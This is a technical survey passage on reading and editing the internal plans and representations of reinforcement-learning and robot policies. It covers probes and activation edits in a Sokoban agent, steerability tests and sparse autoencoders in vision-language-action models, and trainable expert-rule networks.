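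| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, probably because almost any large disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it, which leaves only the long route. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's path, so a few of them must have worked on a large share of levels. Success fell when the researchers left the short route alone and only added the direction vectors, especially for the agent's path. Part of the effect in the table therefore comes from closing off the short route, which takes less precision than writing in another. The box routes in layer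 3 are the clearest result, because random vectors hardly ever worked there. Each set of 200 levels came from only 25 distinct designs, which the researchers rotated and reflected.

In another experiment, editing the agent's plan improved its performance. The researchers built 200 levels similar to the corridor puzzles, and the agent solved none of them without extra thinking time. Editing the plan at the corridor entrance to show the agent walking in, or the box moving out of the way, let it solve some of them. This is hard to explain as disruption, since random damage rarely helps. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path worked well, but editing the box's route did no better than a random vector.

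These interventions are stronger evidence than decoding alone because they test a prediction that could easily have failed. The researchers learned the vectors from ordinary play, without reference to detours. If the probes had picked up a by-product, adding their weights to the memory should have had no effect or a haphazard one. Instead, the agent typically took a coherent detour and still solved the level. In the examples shown, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, although the researchers had written in only its first square.

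### Which box comes next

The arrows are an incomplete plan because they show where each box will go but not which box the agent will push first. This helps explain why the first study's probes for the move a given number of steps ahead did little better than probes on the raw board. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and added probes for the next box the agent will move, the next target it will fill and its next action. They also tested edits on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones.

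Their edits were more precise. If $p$ is a probe's weight vector and $h$ the network's activations at a square, they changed $h$ just enough to raise the probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\;\alpha-p^\top h).$$

The researchers also set the scores of competing directions to zero. The "average" column below gives the share of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. For the "best case" column, they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked.

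| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case is a generous measure, but the agent often didn't follow edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave, and a network that doesn't follow such an edit may still be using the plan. The next-box probe decodes the next box fairly well, but editing what it reads rarely changes which box the agent moves, so a probe that decodes well may still be a poor way to control the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the memory may have contradicted the edit.

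The two studies seem to disagree about the agent's own path, with success rates above 90% in one and an average of 7.1% in the other, but their tests were very different. In the specially built levels, the agent had to walk some distance before reaching any box, and the researchers edited every square of the short route. In ordinary difficult levels, much of the agent's path depends on where it has to stand to push the boxes. The box routes are therefore probably the main plan, and the agent's path is filled in around them.

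The box-direction probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. It also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan was worse than usual when such a circle began, with an F1 of 51% compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes. The plan then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60. Holding the agent still for six moves at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent was evidently using the circles to gain time to compute, which would have been hard to guess from its movements alone.

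The next-action probes scored 85.0% for left, 91.9% for down and 92.2% for right. The network's final layers accept only boards of the original size, but the probes work square by square, so the researchers could use them to replace those layers. The modified agent solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions, but these successes show that the planning part of the network can work on boards larger than those it was trained on.

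### How the network extends a plan

Probes show that a plan is present, but not how the network constructs it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the construction in the same trained network, starting with its 96 channels. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, viewed across the whole board. Many channels can be read without a probe. One, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The paper classifies 59 as "path channels", which hold the future movements of the boxes, the agent or both. In the robot policy that Ahmed and colleagues examined, by contrast, no single unit reliably matched a concept.

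To check the classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Directly editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the probe's best result of 82.5%. The improvement over the probe was larger for the agent's own movement, from 20.7% to 53.2%. The researchers attribute this to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

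Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others the period after that. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times, a case the original square-by-square questions leave out. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a short-term channel holds the first move and a long-term channel holds the second. Once the first box has passed, the second move transfers to the short-term channel.

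The plan grows through the network's convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that combine each square with its neighbours. A simplified example is a row of squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The box has to be pushed right from squares 1 to 5. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that read the board activate the "push right" channel next to the important objects, here on square 1 (the box) and square 5 (just before the target).
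2. A forward kernel copies activation one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Squares 2 and 4 become active, then square 3, and the two ends meet.
3. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.
4. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the route from going any further. The same extension kernels carry negative activation back along a dead end and erase it.
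5. If two short-term directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. In another level, they turned the negative activation at a wall positive, and the network's route then went through the wall. In a similar test on 512 levels, blocking the negative signal prevented a route from being erased in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more DRC networks trained from different random starts.

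The comparison with bidirectional search is now much better supported, because the forward and backward extension is visible in the weights. The comparison is more debatable when it comes to evaluation. In 2024 the group had concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several complete plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later work does find competing routes, but the network tends to choose whichever connects first, which is usually a short one. When the researchers started the network with two partial routes that each had two squares left to fill, it chose the one of length 13 over the one of length 7. An algorithm that compared the routes' lengths would have chosen the shorter one.

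Knowing the mechanism also made it possible to fix a failure on large boards, where the activation faded before a long route was complete. In a family of zigzag levels, the original network failed on every board larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve boards up to 25 × 25. The account still doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square can change the chosen route.

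### How far the finding reaches

A memory laid out like the board suits Sokoban unusually well, so other networks might not represent plans the same way. The first study also examined a ResNet, a common image-processing network, with 24 blocks and no memory between moves. Probes again found both kinds of direction at the matching squares. The box routes became clearer up to about the tenth block and the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, so the network may have worked out the boxes' routes before its own. Edits changed its behaviour most reliably in the first block, although the researchers had to make the vectors four times larger. Taufeeque and colleagues also found box directions in a different ResNet, with an F1 of 84.5%. That network computed its plan afresh at every move, so the plan didn't improve over successive moves as DRC's did.

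A ResNet for Sokoban still keeps its activations in a grid that matches the board, as does the DRC agent that the first study trained on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the player collects food and avoids ghosts. The researchers also report evidence of planning in the Mini PacMan agent, which they call preliminary. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other networks and games may produce different algorithms.

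A robot arm's policy may have no grid to match. Someone looking for a plan in it would probably have to probe a whole layer at once, and would first have to guess whether the plan is stored as, say, a path through space, an order of objects or a series of grips.

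## Testing whether the policy uses what was decoded

Editing the decoded plan in the Sokoban agent usually changed its route, which is good evidence that the agent used the plan. Similar tests on robot policies have given more mixed results. Some edits to an accurately decoded quantity have no effect, and others move the robot opposite to the direction an experimenter might expect. The robot policies in this section are vision-language-action models, which learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so the findings may not apply to policies trained by reward, though the tests can be used on either kind.

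### Three grades of evidence

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that people often confuse when they say a network "represents" something. In the paper's example, a robot is told to pick up a red mug, and the quantity of interest is the height of the object named in the instruction.

Let $z$ be the activations at one layer for an input $x$, let $\zeta(x)$ be the true value of the quantity, and let $\varphi(z)=w^\top z+b$ be a linear probe. Its average error on a dataset $D$ of $K$ examples is

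$$R(\varphi;D)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal L\big(\varphi(z_k),\zeta_k\big).$$

The quantity is weakly decodable if this error is low on new examples of the same kind as the training data. This test is easy to pass. For example, if the red mug was the only object the robot picked up in training, a probe could pass by tracking the red mug regardless of the instruction.

Strong decodability requires the same probe to give the right value, without retraining, after a change $T$ to the input that changes the correct answer. For example, the instruction might name a blue bowl instead. The requirement is met when $R(\varphi;D_T)$ is low, where $D_T$ pairs the activations $z(T(x_k))$ with the new values $\zeta(T(x_k))$.

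For steerability, the input stays as it is and the researcher edits the activations:

$$\tilde z=z+\frac{\zeta(T(x))-\zeta(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Because $w^\top w=\lVert w\rVert^2$, the edit changes the probe's output by exactly the desired amount. The researcher then measures how far the resulting actions are from those the policy would take if the input really had changed:

$$R_S=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}d\big(\pi(\tilde z_k),\,\pi(z(T(x_k)))\big),$$

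where $d$ is a distance between action distributions. If the edit adds 5 cm to the mug's height, the arm should reach as it would for a mug 5 cm higher. An arm that merely moves differently doesn't pass.

### Task progress in $\pi_{0.5}$

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied these tests to $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. They used a version further trained on 5,000 demonstrations of ten simulated tasks. The quantity tested was task progress, defined as the share of the episode remaining, $\tau=1-t/T$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the last one, so it falls from 1 to 0.

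A linear probe on layer 0 of the model's vision-language network decoded progress with an R² of 0.95. Probes did far worse on shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes timing. Because progress in a successful demonstration amounts to timing, this control can't show whether the probe decoded anything beyond elapsed time. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of progress mixes elapsed time with task completion.

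They then swapped the noun in the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", and left the images and joint readings unchanged. An arm halfway to the plate with a pear has made no progress with the apple, so the probe's reading should have returned to 1, but it hardly changed. This is unsurprising at layer 0, where the network has done little to combine words with images. The researchers also averaged the activations over all image patches and words before probing, so the probe had little chance of detecting a mismatch between the two.

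They replaced the faulty probe with one trained at layer 10 on pairs of activations from the same moment, one with the original instruction and one with the noun swapped. They labelled every swapped case as zero progress ($\tau=1$) and added a penalty that pushed the two readings apart, more strongly later in the episode. The new probe's output stayed near 1 for the swapped instruction and followed progress for the original one, but its R² fell to 0.33, which the researchers attribute partly to the approximate labels and partly to the layer.

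They count this as strong decodability, but their definition rules out retraining, and this probe was trained on noun swaps. It may have learned to detect when the instruction doesn't fit the scene. A test with a different change, such as moving the pear back to its starting place, would be more convincing.

The policy also ignored the noun. When the instruction named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten episodes. The repaired probe therefore responds to a difference that didn't show in the robot's movements, and the first probe, which ignored the noun, better predicted what the robot would do. Checking whether the robot is doing what it was told still requires the repaired probe, even if its R² is poor.

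*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found the same gap in five vision-language-action models. Linear probes identified the type of instruction (correct, empty, negated and so on) with over 99% accuracy, but most of the models relied on the instruction much less when the scene made the task obvious. $\pi_{0.5}$ did the task in 29 of 30 episodes when told *not* to.

### What a failed edit can show

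To test steering, Bhardwaj and colleagues edited layer 0 to move the decoded progress forward by 20% of the episode. Separate probes on the 17 later layers showed no change in decoded progress, even at the next layer. The policy's actions also didn't come close to those 20% later in the demonstration. The researchers conclude that progress is not steerable, but note that they tried only one direction, at one layer, with one strength.

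The best direction for reading a quantity from the activations can be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose that one activation equals progress plus some noise, and a second equals that noise alone. The ideal probe subtracts the second from the first, so $w=(1,-1)$. To raise the reading by 0.2, the steering formula adds 0.1 to the first activation and subtracts 0.1 from the second. But when progress really rises by 0.2, the first activation rises by 0.2 and the second stays the same. The edit therefore gives the right reading, but the rest of the network may respond to it quite differently than to a real rise in progress.

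Curvature causes a similar problem. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* gives the example of a quantity $t$ represented by the activations $(t,\cos t,\sin t)$. The first coordinate equals $t$, but increasing it alone moves the activations off the spiral where they normally lie. A failed edit is therefore evidence that the edit was unsuitable, but only weak evidence that the policy doesn't use the quantity.

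### An alarm for stalled progress

A warning signal doesn't have to be steerable. Bhardwaj and colleagues built an alarm by comparing the decoded progress with a schedule:

$$V(t)=\varphi(z_t)-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mathbb E[T]}\right),$$

where $\mathbb E[T]$ is the usual length of the task. If a task normally takes 100 steps, 40% of it should remain at step 60. A probe reading of 0.75 at that point gives $V=0.35$, meaning that the robot seems to be well behind. The alarm goes off when $V$ first exceeds a threshold.

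The researchers tested the progress alarm by adding noise, colour shifts, blur or black patches to the camera images partway through simulated episodes. The table compares the alarm's AUC with that of SAFE-MLP, a small neural network that, unlike the alarm, needs examples of disturbed episodes for training.

| What was new to the detector | Scored by | Progress alarm | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
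| Task | Moment | 0.833 | 0.935 |
| Task | Episode | 0.851 | 0.917 |
| Type of disturbance | Moment | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| Type of disturbance | Episode | 0.960 | 0.894 |

The progress alarm did better on unfamiliar disturbances and worse on unfamiliar tasks. Its advantage on disturbances makes sense because real deployments produce failures nobody has collected examples of.

The alarm partly measures elapsed time, though. At step 130 of a task that normally takes 100, the schedule gives $-0.3$, so $V$ is 0.3 even if the probe correctly reads zero. An episode's score is the highest value that $V$ reaches, so any episode that runs long enough scores high whatever the probe reads. The study doesn't compare the alarm with the obvious baseline, a timer alone. The alarm also uses the layer-0 probe, so it would probably miss a robot that carries the wrong fruit to the plate at normal speed.

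### Belief edits and action edits

When an edit changes the robot's movements, the direction of the change helps show what the edit altered. The MolmoBot study distinguishes belief edits, which change the policy's estimate of its current state, from action edits, which change the command.

MolmoBot's wrist can turn from −172.8° to +172.8°, and as it turns, the activations at layer 9 of the action network trace an open arc. The direction in activation space that corresponds to turning further changes along the arc, so no single vector works everywhere. The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder to map the activations onto an exact circle and back. To add a 40° rotation, they moved the current point 40° around the circle, mapped the old and new points back to activations, and added the difference to the network's activations.

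After a single edit in the middle of a rollout, the next eight commanded movements turned the wrist in the direction opposite to the edit, by about 0.33° for each degree written. When the researchers kept the edit in place for 32 steps, the wrist again turned in the opposite direction, by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle.

A simple feedback rule explains most of this. Suppose the wrist should be at angle $g$, the policy estimates its current angle as $\hat\theta$, and the command is a turn of $k(g-\hat\theta)$. Adding $\delta$ to the estimate changes the command by $-k\delta$, so with $k=0.33$, adding 40° to the estimate changes the turn by about −13°. If the edit stays in place, the wrist keeps turning until the edited estimate reaches the goal. Then $\theta+\delta=g$, so the real angle $\theta$ is off by $-\delta$, which is close to the measured error.

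This reversal could count as a success under the definition of steerability above, because the policy should turn the wrist back if it really had turned 40° too far. An experimenter who expected the wrist to follow the edit would have recorded a failure. The prediction has to be based on what the quantity represents in the policy, and it's best to write it down before running the test.

For the gripper, the researchers used gradient descent to find, at each of many recorded moments, a vector that reversed the open or close command when added at layer 32 of the action network. The search penalised arm movement, jerky motion and large edits. Because it optimised the command directly, the reversal was expected. The direction of the edits is more informative. They pointed from the cluster of open-gripper activations towards the closed-gripper cluster, and vice versa, although the search did not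 use these clusters.

A single direction captured about 70% of the variation among the edits and was enough to reverse the command, but it also disturbed the arm joints. Using more directions removed the excess disturbance. The researchers examined the commands the network produced but didn't execute them.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In MolmoBot's vision-language network, probes could still decode the upcoming gripper command at layer 28, but edits there reversed the command no more often than a control edit did. Probably too few layers of the action network remained for the edit to affect.

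### Sparse autoencoders and the events in a task

The edits so far started from a quantity that somebody chose. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for candidate quantities without labels. It is a small network that turns a vector of activations $h$ into a longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

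TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. Each entry $z_i$ is a feature, and $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. If superposition packs many quantities into a few coordinates, the longer list is meant to give each quantity its own feature.

The autoencoder doesn't give the features meanings, and there are far too many to test each one on a robot. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, choose which to test by looking for features that change at recurring events in the robot's movement. They studied $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. For OpenVLA, they expanded 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, with about 64 active at a time. The procedure has five steps:

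1. Record 50 rollouts of each task and train an autoencoder on the activations of each chosen layer.
2. Find keyframes in each rollout. A program picks the smallest set of points for which straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the gripper's path. There are about four per rollout, and more on long tasks.
3. Cluster the keyframes of each task by camera image, robot state and time elapsed, and keep the clusters that occur in at least half of the rollouts. Using all three helps to separate a grasp from a release at nearly the same spot. A vision-language model can name the clusters, but the ranking doesn't use the names.
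4. Rank the features by how sharply they change at these events.
5. Edit the top features while the policy controls the robot and measure what happens.

The ranking in step 4 compares a feature's activity in the five steps on either side of a keyframe at time $t$ with three templates: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. The score for a template $q$ is

$$s=\max\Big(0,\sum_{j=-5}^{5}q(j)\,z_{t+j}\Big).$$

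Each template's values sum to zero, so a feature with constant activity scores zero, however strong that activity is. The program averages the scores over occurrences of the event, keeping the best template in each rollout.

For step 5, the researchers multiply one feature by a factor $\alpha$ and add only the resulting difference to the original activations:

$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i d_i.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the feature, and $\alpha=1.5$ amplifies it by half. Everything that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place.

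The keyframes come only from the gripper's path, so the procedure can miss events that don't bend the path, such as an object slipping out of the fingers.

### Accurate reconstructions that break the policy

An autoencoder that explains nearly all the variance in the activations may still lose information the policy needs. Jin and colleagues tested for this by replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction and letting the policy act. The percentages are averages over four groups of tasks.

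| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Normal success | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, vision-language network, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, action network, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

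Variance explained mostly reflects the largest components of the activations, and a policy's actions can depend on small ones. OpenVLA also selects each part of an action from 256 discrete values, so a small error can change which value it selects. In the failed rollouts, the arm typically nearly stopped. The camera image then stopped changing, and so did the policy's output. Jin and colleagues think $\pi_{0.5}$ is more tolerant of small errors because it produces continuous movements.

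That tolerance depends on how the autoencoder works. Grant and colleagues averaged $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations over the 50 movements it plans at once and trained autoencoders on the averages. The reconstructions had an R² above 0.95, but inserting them in place of the original activations cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had erased the differences between successive movements. Anyone drawing conclusions about a policy from sparse features should run this replacement test first.

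### What single-feature edits showed

Jin and colleagues chose layer 31 for OpenVLA based on the replacement test. Removing one of the top five event-aligned features there cut average success from 68.0% to 48.8%. Removing features chosen only for high activity, either near events or throughout the task, cut it to about 64%, and removing random features had no effect. On OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity therefore helped identify the features that affected success.

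In $\pi_{0.5}$, removing any single feature from the vision-language network barely affected the success rate. In the action network, removing a top feature left the success rate between 0% and 15%, whichever of the three rankings had selected it, while removing random features left it between 73% and 96%.

A large drop in success after a feature is suppressed shows that the policy depends on that feature, but not what the feature means. If a feature stood for one task's grasp, removing it should hurt that task most. The researchers chose features from events in one task and suppressed them in that task and in another. On OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. On $\pi_{0.5}$, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. Many of these features probably correspond to movements that the tasks share.

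Another check compared sparse features with other directions, using edits of equal size. In $\pi_{0.5}$'s action network, partly suppressing the selected feature reduced success from 99% to 77%, while an edit along an ordinary principal component reduced it to 79.5% and one along a random direction to 89%. Much of the damage therefore comes from disturbing the layer in any direction. On OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a clear effect. The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point, and at most two of the top five matched between two training runs.

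Graded changes in movement are better evidence of specific control than task failures are. Amplifying one feature of $\pi_{0.5}$'s action network by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and amplifying another in a different task added 6.1 cm. Every trial still succeeded. However, the second feature came from the random control group rather than the event ranking. In a follow-up with a different feature, the gain was only 0.9 cm, and it disappeared when the robot received an unrelated instruction.

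### Replacing a whole layer

Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of entire layers in $\pi_{0.5}$ during one task and inserted them while the robot faced another. The robot's movements followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time, while random edits of the same size gave results at chance level. On a physical arm, the insertion produced the recorded task in all 26 rollouts, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials.

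They conclude that the policy replays movements tied to fixed coordinates. But they inserted the activations into the last two of the action network's 18 layers, after which almost nothing can respond to the new scene, so even a policy that tracked objects perfectly would replay its old movements. Changing the scene and leaving the activations alone is a fairer test. When Bhardwaj and colleagues did this by swapping the positions of the named fruit and another object, $\pi_{0.5}$ grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and reached for the original location in the rest. This supports the claim that the policy memorised positions, at least for that task.

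### Detecting failures from named features

Ahmed and colleagues combined sparse features with failure detection. They gave the features names such as "gripper closing next", using the same 90% rule that no single unit of OpenVLA had met. Their detector tracks whether each named feature is active, what fraction of the recent past it has been active, and how often it switches on and off.

On $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, the detector's AUC was 0.991, about the same as the 0.988 of a detector that used all the activations. It raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 6% for the other detector. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. A timer alone took 158 steps, so the detector does more than measure duration. On a physical robot, the main version scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, with intervals that included chance. The researchers attribute this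 to operators stopping failed attempts about two seconds after they went wrong.

The detector can also list the features that contributed most to an alarm, and a language model turns the list into a short diagnosis. The type of failure in the diagnosis was correct for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Even a correct list explains why the alarm went off, which may differ from why the robot failed.

To test whether the policy acts through the named features, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at a time at a high value. On OpenVLA, the arm then made the named motion for 12 of 14 motion concepts, in at least 92% of steps compared with at most 25% without the edit. On $\pi_{0.5}$, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Probes trained on labels showed the same reversal, so they conclude that it lies in how $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes its decisions.

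It could also be a compensation effect like the one in MolmoBot's wrist. $\pi_{0.5}$ refines a draft of its movements over several rounds, with the current draft as input to each round. A feature that tracks the draft would predict the final movement well, but raising it could make the network correct the draft in the opposite direction. Neither study tests this explanation.

### What each test allows one to say

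| Result | Justified claim | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats the raw-input, untrained-network and timing baselines on new episodes | The quantity is decodable under these conditions | Whether the probe relies on something that usually accompanies the quantity |
| The same probe, without retraining, stays correct after a relevant change to the input | The reading follows the quantity under that kind of change | Whether the policy's actions depend on it |
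| An alarm beats a timer on new tasks and new kinds of failure | The signal is useful for warnings in similar conditions | What caused the failure |
| The policy still succeeds when a reconstruction replaces its activations | The autoencoder keeps what these tasks require | What any feature means |
| Removing a feature does more damage than random edits of equal size | The policy depends on that direction | Which quantity the direction carries |
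| An edit changes behaviour in the predicted direction and by the predicted amount, and the rest of the behaviour stays intact | The policy uses the quantity, at that layer and in those situations | Whether it also uses the quantity elsewhere |
| The robot moves against an edit, in proportion to its size | The edit probably changed an estimate of the current state | Whether the network encodes the action with the opposite sign |
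| An edit has no effect | That edit doesn't control the policy | Whether another direction, layer or strength would |
| Inserting a whole layer from another task transfers the behaviour | The layer carries enough information to determine the movement | Which part matters, and how earlier layers chose the movement |

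## Writing expert rules into a policy that can still learn

A designer can write an expert's rules into the policy, rather than search a trained network for the expert's concepts, and let reinforcement learning adjust the rules to earn more reward. This gives the policy a sensible start, but the training that improves a rule can also change its meaning.

### From advice to a trainable rule

Suppose an expert on the cart-and-pole task advises, "If the pole leans right, push right." Getting this guideline into a policy takes five steps:

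1. Ask the expert what to do in which circumstances, and what to do when none of the rules applies.
2. Turn each circumstance into a predicate, a true-or-false statement about the state. "Leans right" becomes "angle > 0", which requires a feature that the policy can observe, a threshold and the right units.
3. Build the predicates and recommended actions into the policy in a form that training can adjust.
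4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning.
5. Read the rules back and compare them with the originals, ideally together with the expert.

In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay (2019) tested whether ordinary people can do the first two steps. Their 15 participants, mostly computer science students, wrote rules for two simulated drones that have to stay above two moving wildfires. Each participant first talked through a strategy, then used an interface to build a decision tree from ready-made checks (such as "Fire 1 is to my west") and moves. The session took about 45 minutes.

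With the ready-made checks, nobody had to choose a threshold or find out what the drones can observe, which is the hardest part of step 2. Mistakes are still easy to make. One participant, describing the strategy after building the tree, mixed up "drone" and "fire" and had the drone move east if the target was to the west. Reading each rule back to its writer with a concrete example would probably catch most such mistakes before training.

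### How a ProLoNet stores a rule

An ordinary decision tree asks a yes-or-no question at each node and gives an action at each leaf. Gradient-based training can't adjust it, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing and occasionally flips the answer. Silva and Gombolay's networks, called ProLoNets (short for propositional logic nets), replace each question with a soft one:

$$D=\sigma\big(\alpha(w^\top x-c)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

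Here $x$ is the state, $w$ has a weight for each feature, $c$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the decision is. $D$ is the degree to which the predicate is true. To encode a rule about one feature, the designer sets that feature's weight to 1 and all the others to 0.

For the rule about the pole, $w=1$ for the angle and $c=0$. If the pole leans right by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), $D$ is $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$ at $\alpha=10$ and $\sigma(5)=0.99$ at $\alpha=100$. Silva and Gombolay start with $\alpha=1$, which gives only 0.51, barely better than chance. If the angle were in degrees, $\alpha=1$ would give 0.95. A designer therefore has to choose $\alpha$ to suit the units, or rescale the features first.

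Each leaf holds a weight for every action. The network multiplies the probabilities along the path to each leaf, then uses the products to average the leaves' action weights. Suppose the tree first checks whether the cart is near the right edge, and pushes left if so and applies the pole rule otherwise. If the first node gives 0.1 for being near the edge and the second gives 0.99 for pushing right, the weight on pushing right is $0.9\times0.99=0.89$, and the weight on pushing left is $0.1+0.9\times0.01=0.11$.

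The paper's description of the method then passes these sums through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities, but its worked example uses the sums directly. With two actions, a softmax would turn a fully confident (1, 0) into 0.73 and 0.27. In one of the test games, which has 44 actions, the recommended action would get only 6%. Anyone reimplementing the method can avoid this by leaving out the softmax or starting with larger leaf weights.

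Training then adjusts $w$, $c$, $\alpha$ and the leaf weights with PPO. In the simplest tree, with one rule and two leaves, the probability of pushing right is $D$, and its sensitivity to the threshold is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial c}=-\alpha D(1-D).$$

At a lean of 0.2 radians, the magnitude of this gradient is about 1 for $\alpha=10$ but 0.0000002 for $\alpha=100$. A very sharp rule follows the expert closely but learns almost nothing from states far from its threshold. A designer who expects a rule to need correction should therefore make it softer.

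A small tree may not have room for a better policy, so ProLoNets can grow. The agent keeps a second, deeper copy of the tree, in which a random new node with two random leaves replaces each leaf. It acts with the original tree and trains both. After each episode, it compares the entropy $H$ of each leaf $l$, a measure of how evenly the leaf spreads its weight over actions, with that of the two leaves below it in the deeper copy. It adopts the new node if

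$$H(l)>H(l_1)+H(l_2)+\epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon=0.1$. In the paper's example, a leaf split 50–50 gives way to two leaves split 90–10 and 10–90. With that $\epsilon$, however, the example fails the test, since $0.69<0.33+0.33+0.1$. Both new leaves would have to favor one action by about 92%. The nodes that the tree does adopt started from random weights on every feature, so nobody wrote them and they may be hard to read.

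### What the rules gained

Silva and Gombolay tested ProLoNets on balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing a minigame of the strategy game StarCraft II in which three soldiers hunt enemies. The table gives average rewards. For the last three rows, they flipped the signs of a random share of the starting parameters to imitate mistakes.

| Starting point | Cart and pole | Lunar lander | StarCraft minigame |
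|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules, with growth | 449 | 86 | 8.9 |
| Expert rules, no growth | 415 | 49 | 8.8 |
| Random parameters | 401 | 55 | −1.3 |
| Expert rules, about 5% flipped | 426 | 50 | 5.1 |
| Expert rules, about 10% flipped | 369 | 45 | 5.9 |
| Expert rules, about 15% flipped | 424 | 45 | 4.1 |

The rules made a large difference only in the minigame. On the lander, expert rules without growth did no better than a random start, and the gain from growth is uncertain because the scores vary by about 20 to 30 points either way.

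The most striking result came from the full game of StarCraft II, where the agent saw a summary of 193 numbers and chose among 44 high-level actions, such as constructing a particular building. Before training, the ProLoNet won 14% of games against the easiest built-in opponent. After training, it won every game against the two easiest opponents, 82% against the medium one and 26% against the hard one. The other agents, including a network that first imitated the same rules and one that took only its structure from them, won no games. The researchers also undid any update that lowered the chance of winning, which helped protect the rules.

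In the wildfire task, a score of 0 would mean that the drones were always exactly above the fires. The participants' trees had a median score of −23 before training and −7.9 after it. The best baseline, a ProLoNet with random parameters, started at −87 and reached only −52 after training. People with no experience of the task had evidently written useful rules, although the interface gave them a preset vocabulary.

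### Drift away from the expert's rule

These results show that the rules help the agent learn, but not that the rules remain intact after training. Silva and Gombolay measured the average squared difference between the starting parameters and those at later stages of training, and found that the policies kept moving away from their starting points. They count this in the method's favor because it shows that the agent does more than repeat its instructions, but it's a problem for someone who wants to read the policy.

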